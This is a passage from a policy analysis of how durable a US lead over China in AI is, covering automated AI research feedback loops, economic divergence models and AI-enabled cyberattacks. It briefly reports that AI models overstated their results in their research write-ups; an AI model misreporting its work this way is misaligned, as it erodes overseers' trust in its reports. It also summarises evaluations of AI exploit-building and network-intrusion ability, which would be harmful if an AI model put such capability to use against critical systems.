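Anthropic has a commercial interest, and its first scenario is also far from anything testers have measured. Its lead of 12 to 24 months is about three times the four to seven months that AISI found in July. There is also little sign that the lead is growing towards that length. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and in December AISI said the gap had stayed roughly the same since. Epoch AI's general figure rose by only a month between October 2025 and May 2026. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, says China is not falling further behind.

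This evidence counts against the idea that America's chips are already widening its lead over China. It is weaker evidence against the first scenario, which depends on policies that were not in force when Anthropic wrote. Anthropic attributes the steady gap to Chinese companies using American chips and copying American models. The White House likewise alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. If this explanation is right, closing the loopholes could slow China down considerably, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on them.

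### What each government could know

A government can learn more about its own companies than the public can. For the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. Officials could also ask a company about its unreleased models, although the company might not know everything a new model can do.

The American and Chinese governments know much less about each other's models than about their own side's. American testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, but only after its release. AISI says it probably underestimates such models slightly because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. Chinese testers can likewise use America's public models but not its internal ones. Tests of public models therefore give each government only a lower bound on what its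 rival can do.

Suppose again that the leader releases comparable models three months before the other side, and that each side may be holding its best models back for up to six months. As far as an outsider can tell, the leader could be anywhere from three months behind to nine months ahead. If the leader's government knows that its own companies hold models for six months, it can narrow the range to between three and nine months ahead. In the earlier example, leads of three and nine months gave usable windows of zero and five months, so the government still could not tell whether it had any time to act.

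## Could automated AI research stretch a lead of months?

A lead of four to seven months leaves little time for anything as slow as a military operation. It would matter much more if the leader could use those months to automate AI research and extend the lead before the follower automated its own research.

### The software feedback loop

The loop starts when a company has a model that can do research with little human help. The company runs thousands of copies on its chips, and they find algorithms that get more work out of the same hardware. The company uses those algorithms to build a better model or run more copies of the old one, which speeds up the next round of research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this could produce extremely fast progress even without additional chips.

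But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson's condition for acceleration weighs one effect against the other. Each doubling of research effort, counted cumulatively, must yield more than one doubling of software quality, which here means the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Let r be the number of doublings of quality per doubling of effort. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, then

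time for the next doubling of quality = time for the last one × 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the second takes 4.2 months, the third 3.0 and the fourth 2.1, so software becomes 16 times as good in about 15 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the same improvement takes seven and a half years.

We can now add a follower that has the same chips and enters the loop four months after the leader. Each side enters with a software quality of 1.

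| Months since the leader entered | Leader and follower, r = 2 | Ratio | Leader and follower, r = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 and 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2.7 and 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 and 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 5.8 and 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 and 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 20.9 and 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 and 3.0 | 1.2 |

In both cases the lead in calendar time stays at four months, but the capability gap widens if r is above 1 and shrinks if r is below 1.

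The accelerating case can't go on indefinitely. If r is 2, software quality in the formula becomes infinite after about 20 months, so some limit would have to slow progress before then. r is also unlikely to stay constant, since good ideas may run out.

Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence on how much research effort has improved algorithms suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But during that period the human researchers also got many more chips every year, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their work.

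### Chips and training time

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes research labour ten times as productive but the chips stay the same, progress becomes only 3.5 times as fast. So when better software increases labour but not the number of experiments, progress accelerates only if r is above a higher threshold of 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If labour and experiments matter equally, r has to be above 2, and the accelerating case in the table would settle into doublings of constant length.

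Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could ease this constraint by reducing the chip time each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If every doubling of software quality halves that chip time, the number of experiments grows as fast as labour and the bar drops back to 1. Whether this happens depends on which experiments researchers need. Tests on small models take less chip time as algorithms improve. But if researchers can see an idea's value only at the scale of the largest models, and companies keep making those models larger, the increase in size cancels the reduction.

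Training time is a separate limit, because training a model from scratch takes months. With r at 2, the fifth doubling would take a month and a half, which is less than a training run. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could also shorten the runs, but a company that uses that efficiency to finish sooner gives up some of the improvement in the model. Any fixed minimum on training time helps the follower because it caps the leader's pace.

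### What AI can already do

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the time a human needs. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a human.

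This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The growth rate, a doubling about every 3.6 months, looks more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption, but that a systematic error in human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That range would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

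A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real research, with clear instructions and, mostly, automatic scoring. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those estimates from scores on a general index, which may account for some of the difference, but the inference would have to be far off to account for all of it.

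*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments by giving them eight open-ended research problems. The model designs the experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions. Every model uses the same coding agent, so its own programming skill doesn't affect the result. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a type of AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard to beat.

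Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed about 43% of the computing to reach the same score. Each run cost roughly a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months, so the recent jump is mostly in how efficiently models reach a result. That still matters for the feedback loop, because a researcher who wastes fewer experiments needs fewer chips.

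*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that came closer to testing invention than Sherburn's, which gave models ready-made research problems. Models had to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique and still did not fully solve the task.

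One technique is a small sample, but other tests of research judgement give similar results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method would also penalise a brilliant idea that nobody had yet had. In a test by Anthropic, experienced safety researchers judged which of two research proposals was better and agreed with the majority view 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

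### Half-automated research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is vague, so the growth is more informative than the 26% figure.

For a more independent check, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is under half, because a company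 whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, which also speed up the work.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Capability also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, raises the figure to about ten because new ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

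If Cotra is roughly right, the chip bottleneck is already severe, since a tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress. That twofold gain would also show that research can speed up a good deal while people still do the parts that AI does badly. Full automation would remove a separate limit, the time that human work takes. If humans have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

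These results suggest that AI can carry out research and steer it within a problem someone else has set, but is still poor at deciding what to try, which leaves it well short of full automation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on actual tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But most of the tests used public models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

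### Fast and slow forecasts

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar projection that Benjamin Todd made from Anthropic's internal figures. In that projection, Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published the best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. Mowshowitz judges from METR's finding that actual progress is several months ahead of that scenario.

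The researcher Ege Erdil expects much slower progress. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Part of this disagreement is about whether last year's trend can continue. Tadepalli's result favours the slower view. If growth in research computing caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, further speed-up depends on buying chips, and factories can't double their output every few months. The fast forecasts also rely heavily on evidence from one company over one year. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for believing AI is the main cause.

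On the other hand, forecasters have recently expected too little progress. Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The faster forecasts have been more accurate in 2026. But Todd's dates depend on AI improving at choosing problems about as quickly as it has improved at solving them, and there is little sign of that yet in the tests of judgement. Even Erdil's 20% is high enough for a government to take seriously.

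### Would the follower stay close?

A follower can enter the loop once its own models are good enough to do the research, which would happen roughly as many months after the leader as the follower was already behind. If the two sides then had equal chips and learned nothing from each other, the lead in months would stay the same, as it does in the table.

With fewer chips, the follower falls behind in months too. Suppose it again enters the loop four months late, but its research goes half as fast. It then needs 24 months to reach the level that the leader reaches in month 12, so it arrives in month 28 and the lead has grown from 4 months to 16. Automated research could stretch a short lead this way whether r is above or below 1. Half the chips would probably slow research by less than half, because doubling the size of a research team rarely doubles its output. But estimates of China's disadvantage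 in computing power range from less than a factor of two to a factor of seven.

The lead could also grow well before full automation. If the leader's AI improved at 1.9 times the old pace and the follower's at the old pace, a four-month lead would grow by 0.9 months every month and exceed nine months within half a year. Tests of public models show no such widening between American and Chinese systems. Chinese companies may also be speeding up, or copying more, or the gap may have begun to widen among unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are counted. METR found a speed-up of 1.4 times rather than 1.9 when it included models from all developers, but it thinks differences in how companies tune their models to benchmarks could explain the lower figure.

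Publishing a method narrows its inventor's lead. Once its inventors had published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, any company could use it, and newer AI models learned the idea from their training data. A follower that reads about a method still has to train a model with it, which could take months. Companies seem well aware that their methods would be valuable to others. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Followers gain less from the open literature as automated research produces more results that companies keep private.

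Stealing the leader's automated researcher would help the follower faster than reading about it, because the follower could enter the loop immediately without a training run of its own. If the stolen copy were up to date, the lead would fall to zero that day, but it would grow again if the follower had fewer chips. At half the leader's speed, with no further thefts, the follower would be four months behind again after four months. If r were well above 1, the difference in capability would be much larger than it was with the original four-month lead, so the follower would have to keep stealing models to stay close.

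## When does an early economic lead fade, and when does it grow?

A short lead in AI could also grow through the economy. Better AI might raise a country's income, which the country might then spend on more chips to train and run still better AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this kind of competition between two countries or blocs.

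Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, in which the lead reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance by copying or investing. The distinction depends on whether the gap will keep growing, so even a 10% lead can be self-reinforcing, while a country five times as rich as its rival has only a temporary lead if the gap is closing.

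### The gaps and how they change

The model tracks gaps in technology (x, how much each unit of human or AI work produces), deployment (z, how much AI labour the economy uses) and hardware (h, the chips, data centres and power available to run AI). If investment responds slowly, it also tracks a gap in capital (k), meaning factories and other equipment. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 is parity, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. The yearly changes are:

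change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if that is positive)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

change in k = δ × (y − k)

Here y is the income gap, which equals αk + (1 − α)(x + z). If capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both countries, the gap is x + z. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in both formulas.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
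|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader improve AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| λz, λh | How fast the deployment and hardware gaps fade | −0.36 to −0.09; −0.37 to −0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
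| μ | How readily extra income becomes extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary boosts to the leader's technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| δ | How fast capital wears out, which sets how fast the capital gap follows income | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| η | Productivity of AI labour relative to human labour, used in calculating z | 1 to 16 |

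The most important of these is λx. If nothing else affects the technology gap, then

gap after t years = starting gap × e^(λx × t)

In a scenario where AI progress hits a wall, Sytsma sets λx to −0.25, and the gap halves in 2.8 years. In an intelligence-explosion scenario it is +0.1, and the gap doubles in 6.9 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling it turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. Starting from a twofold lead:

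| λx | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.84-fold | 1.52-fold | 1.22-fold |
| +0.10 | 2.07-fold | 2.33-fold | 3.14-fold |
| +0.50 | 2.44-fold | 6.58-fold | about 4,600-fold |

### Growth without self-improving AI

A lead can grow even if λx is negative. In the deployment flywheel, wider use of AI produces data and experience, these improve the AI, and better AI is worth using more widely. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

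β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that make the two gaps fade.

If there are too few chips, the flywheel stalls, because the leader cannot use its AI as widely as it would like. But a leader with a higher income can buy more chips, use more AI, learn more and raise its income again. With fast-adjusting capital, this loop makes the lead grow if

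β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, all three gaps fade at 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, and μ, which measures how readily the leader turns extra income into hardware, is 0.05. With plenty of chips, the flywheel is much stronger than the fading (0.08 against 0.0225), and the gap eventually doubles about every five years. With too few chips, the reinvestment loop is weaker than the fading (0.01 against 0.015), and the gap shrinks, although it would take about 32 years to halve. If μ were 0.1 instead, the gap would grow even with too few chips (0.02 against 0.0075). The shortage would then protect the leader rather than hold it back, because the poorer follower could not afford to build as fast.

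A country could start the reinvestment loop without the best models. In a blog post about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma suggests that China might gain an advantage this way, given its record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale. Export controls that kept China from the AI frontier would then not be enough to prevent that advantage.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar loop, in which higher output pays for more research and growth becomes infinite within six years. But the simulation also includes fully automated software research, so it doesn't show that the economic loop could do this alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software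 loop and leave them out of their main estimate.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from the ranges in the table. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast or slow capital. A six-month head start here means that the leader gets the boosts φ, ξ and ψ for six months, after which they fade. It does not mean that the follower's models are six months behind. A boost to technology of 0.5 a year, the middle of the range, would put the leader about 28% ahead after six months.

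| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow capital) | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

The lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made growing leads larger. This follows almost directly from the equations, in which the feedbacks determine whether a gap grows and the head start determines its initial size. The result is therefore not independent evidence that the length of a real head start doesn't matter.

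To open a hundredfold income gap from parity in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With that gap, and at the highest reinvestment rate in the simulations, the leader's yearly spending on hardware would be ten times the follower's entire output.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached this level, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that progress at the technological frontier reinforced itself. They took about ten years on average, and the fastest took about three, according to the blog post *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Only 80 runs reached it mainly through reinvestment in hardware and two through the flywheel, with a median time of about 14.5 years.

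Many of the other "diverging" runs hardly diverged, and those that stayed below 100-fold had an average income ratio of only 1.3 at year 20. A gap can satisfy the condition for growth and still grow very slowly. If λx is −0.10, λh is −0.20, β is 0.5 and μ is 0.05, the reinvestment loop (βμ = 0.025) is stronger than the decay (λxλh = 0.020), but the gap takes about 44 years to double. A government would have little reason to call a lead decisive if it grew that slowly.

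### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. The stronger one, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research, reduces what it learns from deployment and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader's AI spreads, for example by keeping it out of other countries' markets.

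The strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing frontier progress, and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest. Containment prevented the gap in fewer than 1% of these cases. In the slower cases without self-reinforcement, denial prevented the gap in 93% and containment in 19%.

The 12% depends heavily on how large a cut to λx counts as strong denial. Even the strongest version subtracts only 0.06, so a feedback of 0.30 becomes 0.24 and the gap still reinforces itself. Since the positive values are spread evenly up to 0.50, 88% of them would remain positive. A policy that cut λx by 0.30 might leave far fewer positive, though it is unclear how a follower could impose one. In the obvious real-world comparison, American export controls on chips, the leader restricts the follower.

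Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When progress reinforced itself, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began when the gap reached fivefold. But force mattered a great deal in the slower cases, where weak denial that began at a fivefold gap prevented 30% of the hundredfold gaps and strong denial prevented 93%.

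### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that makes about 62.5% of the draws positive. By the stability conditions, the lead grows in every run with a positive λx, whatever the other parameters are. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs with a negative λx. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, because the overall share of hundredfold gaps depends mostly on how much of the range lies above zero.

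Sytsma calculates the top of the range from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how far automation could speed up software progress, assuming that half of that progress matters for the broader economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower. This gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.50. If only a tenth survived, the top would be 0.21, and about a third of runs would converge instead of about a fifth.

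The bottom of the range may also be too high. At −0.30, the fastest fading the simulations allow, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. In Gan's model, copying closes 10.6% of the gap in AI capability each month, so the gap would halve in about six and a half months if the leader did nothing to renew it. That rate is also an assumption, fitted to other forecasters' judgements, and copying an AI method is probably quicker than upgrading a whole economy. Still, followers catch up much more slowly in Sytsma's simulations than in some other models.

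We can't tell from current measurements whether λx is positive. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's general index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and it has been rising. Even a gain above 15% would not be enough to make a lead over another country self-reinforcing, because the leader would also have to advance faster than the follower could copy it.

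The leader can affect how fast others copy its technology. Davidson's Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would be competing to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If American AI helped German factories build better robots, for example, the robots would be in Germany. Controls may also become less effective over time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so export controls and similar measures work only for a limited period.

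Because the model keeps its feedbacks fixed, it exaggerates the largest gaps. At +0.50, a twofold technology lead becomes 4,600-fold in five years, which is hard to take literally. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could become very large but stay finite, rather than grow endlessly, if followers caught up faster as it widened.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which most forecasts of AI's economic effect do not. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates that AI will raise output by between 1% and 45%, mostly over about ten years. If the leader gained the full 45% and an equally rich follower gained nothing, the leader's income would be only 1.45 times the follower's. The Council also cites a model in which AI can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. At that rate, the leader would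 take between 13 and 14 years to become 100 times as rich as a follower growing at 3% a year. So Sytsma's ten years should be counted from when AI can replace workers generally, not from today's lead in models.

### Months compared with years

Economic feedback is too slow to create a decisive edge within the current lead of a few months. Even at +0.50, the top of Sytsma's range, a twofold technology lead grows only to 2.4-fold in six months. A state could gain a decisive advantage that quickly only through a particular capability, such as cyber offense, or through research progress much faster than this model allows.

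A leader whose income advantage grows every year can wait while the follower's options get worse, whereas a leader whose advantage will disappear in six months has to use it before then. Neither kind of lead necessarily means that the leader could defeat the follower, because the model measures income rather than military power. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.

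Some leads could grow for a while and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of its own development until the parts it cannot improve become the bottleneck. Suppose λx is +0.50 for two years and then falls to −0.25. A twofold technology lead would peak at 6.6-fold, then drop to about 2.6-fold in less than three years. The economic window would be temporary, lasting years, even though the lead looked self-reinforcing while it grew.

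A lead can also settle at a constant size. If the leader had a permanent boost to technology of 0.1 a year and the gap faded at a rate of 0.25 a year, the lead would settle at 49%, where the boost offsets the fading. Sytsma's simulations don't cover this case because every head start in them fades, but America's larger supply of computing power might provide such a boost for as long as it lasts.

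Sytsma advises governments to watch whether the feedbacks are strengthening as well as the size of the lead, but that would be hard to do in time. Six months after a twofold lead opens, it would be 1.84-fold if it were fading at 0.25 a year and 2.07-fold if it were growing at 0.1. Each government knows so little about the other's unreleased models that it probably could not tell those apart. After two years the ratios would be 1.52 and 2.33, which are much easier to distinguish, but a window that depended on a six-month lead would have closed long before.

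## Does AI give cyber attackers a temporary advantage over critical systems?

Hacking could give a state a decisive edge much faster than economic growth. AI can already turn some software flaws into working attacks within hours, while a hospital or power company may take months to install a patch. The attacker has an advantage in the meantime, but between great powers that advantage matters only if a break-in can do lasting damage before the defenders catch up.

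### Slow repairs

To fix a flaw, a defender has to find it, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing patches, but installation also depends on maintenance schedules and equipment. A hospital can't switch off its scanners every time an update arrives, and a water company may run its pumps with controllers that stopped receiving updates years ago. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place and forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

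Turning a known flaw into a sophisticated attack can take a human expert days or weeks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, reports that researchers had cut this to hours even with models older than Claude Mythos Preview. In the joint British and American test in July, the best American models turned about half of the browser flaws into such attacks.

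Repairs can take much longer to reach every machine. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England through a flaw in Windows, although Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier. Average repair times don't show how many machines remain vulnerable. Suppose owners install a repair on half of the unrepaired machines each month after its release. Of 10,000 machines, half are repaired within a month, but about 156 are still vulnerable after six months.

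AI may also lengthen the backlog of unrepaired flaws. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that Mythos Preview helped to uncover thousands of critical bugs in weeks. If AI finds 500 flaws and a team can repair 50 a month, the last one waits ten months. Meanwhile, CISA, the federal agency that helps American defenders protect infrastructure, has lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

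In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell tools that defenders might buy in response. But in June a body representing the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had also spoken of months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The companies also hoped to use a "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported.

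### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a reason to expect the advantage to pass from attackers to defenders. They ask what happens to the offense-defense balance when both sides invest more. One of their measures is

ratio-for-success = defender's investment ÷ smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen level of success

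A higher ratio means an easier attack. If a defender spends $10 million and an attacker needs $5 million for an even chance of success, the ratio is 2. If the defender later spends $100 million and the attacker needs $200 million, the ratio has fallen to 0.5, so growth has favoured defense.

Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws. In both, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker while spending is low and the defender once spending is high. They explain this using the example of a border wall. An attacker can go around half a wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany exploited the gap in France's Maginot Line along the Belgian border, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think that doubling both sides' resources would plausibly have favoured the defense. They doubt that the pattern applies to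 missile defense.

An attacker's advantage over software can be temporary because any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with lagging security, makes this point. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use the flaws that only the attacker has found, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and 9 again when it is 90%.

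This assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. If the defender manages that for only a fraction f of them, then

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance of finding each flaw | All repairs in time | 80% in time | 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

When 80% of repairs arrive in time, the number of open flaws still peaks and then declines, but even a perfect search leaves 20 open. When 50% or fewer arrive in time, the number never declines, so better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Whether AI eventually favours defense therefore depends on how quickly repairs are installed as well as on how good the models are. A cloud company that can update its own servers overnight may benefit quite soon, while a water company with obsolete controllers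 may have to replace them first.

The example is crude. If both sides use similar models, they will find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, so the defender's search never ends. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are more flaws than attackers can exploit. A state with thousands of AI agents could exploit far more of them.

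A lead in AI matters most in the middle of this process. If all repairs arrive in time and the leader finds 90% of 100 flaws in the follower's software while the follower finds 60%, the leader has 36 usable flaws. That number falls to 9 once the follower also finds 90%, and to about one if both find 99%. One flaw may still be enough for a break-in, so defenders have to find nearly all of them to be safe.

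The thousands of bugs found with Mythos Preview suggest that defenders are still far from finding every serious flaw in important software, so better AI probably helps attackers for now if they get it first. If defenders were close, each new model would find fewer serious flaws in the same software than the one before. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive capabilities, sometimes in unpredictable ways.

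### What Mythos Preview and later models can do

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview a step-change over earlier models. In one assessment that IAPS describes, the model combined four flaws to compromise a web browser and the operating system under it. Anthropic says this would have taken security experts weeks.

AISI, the British institute, tested the model independently in April 2026. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

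Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the network, so little could be concluded from the failure about its skill with industrial systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

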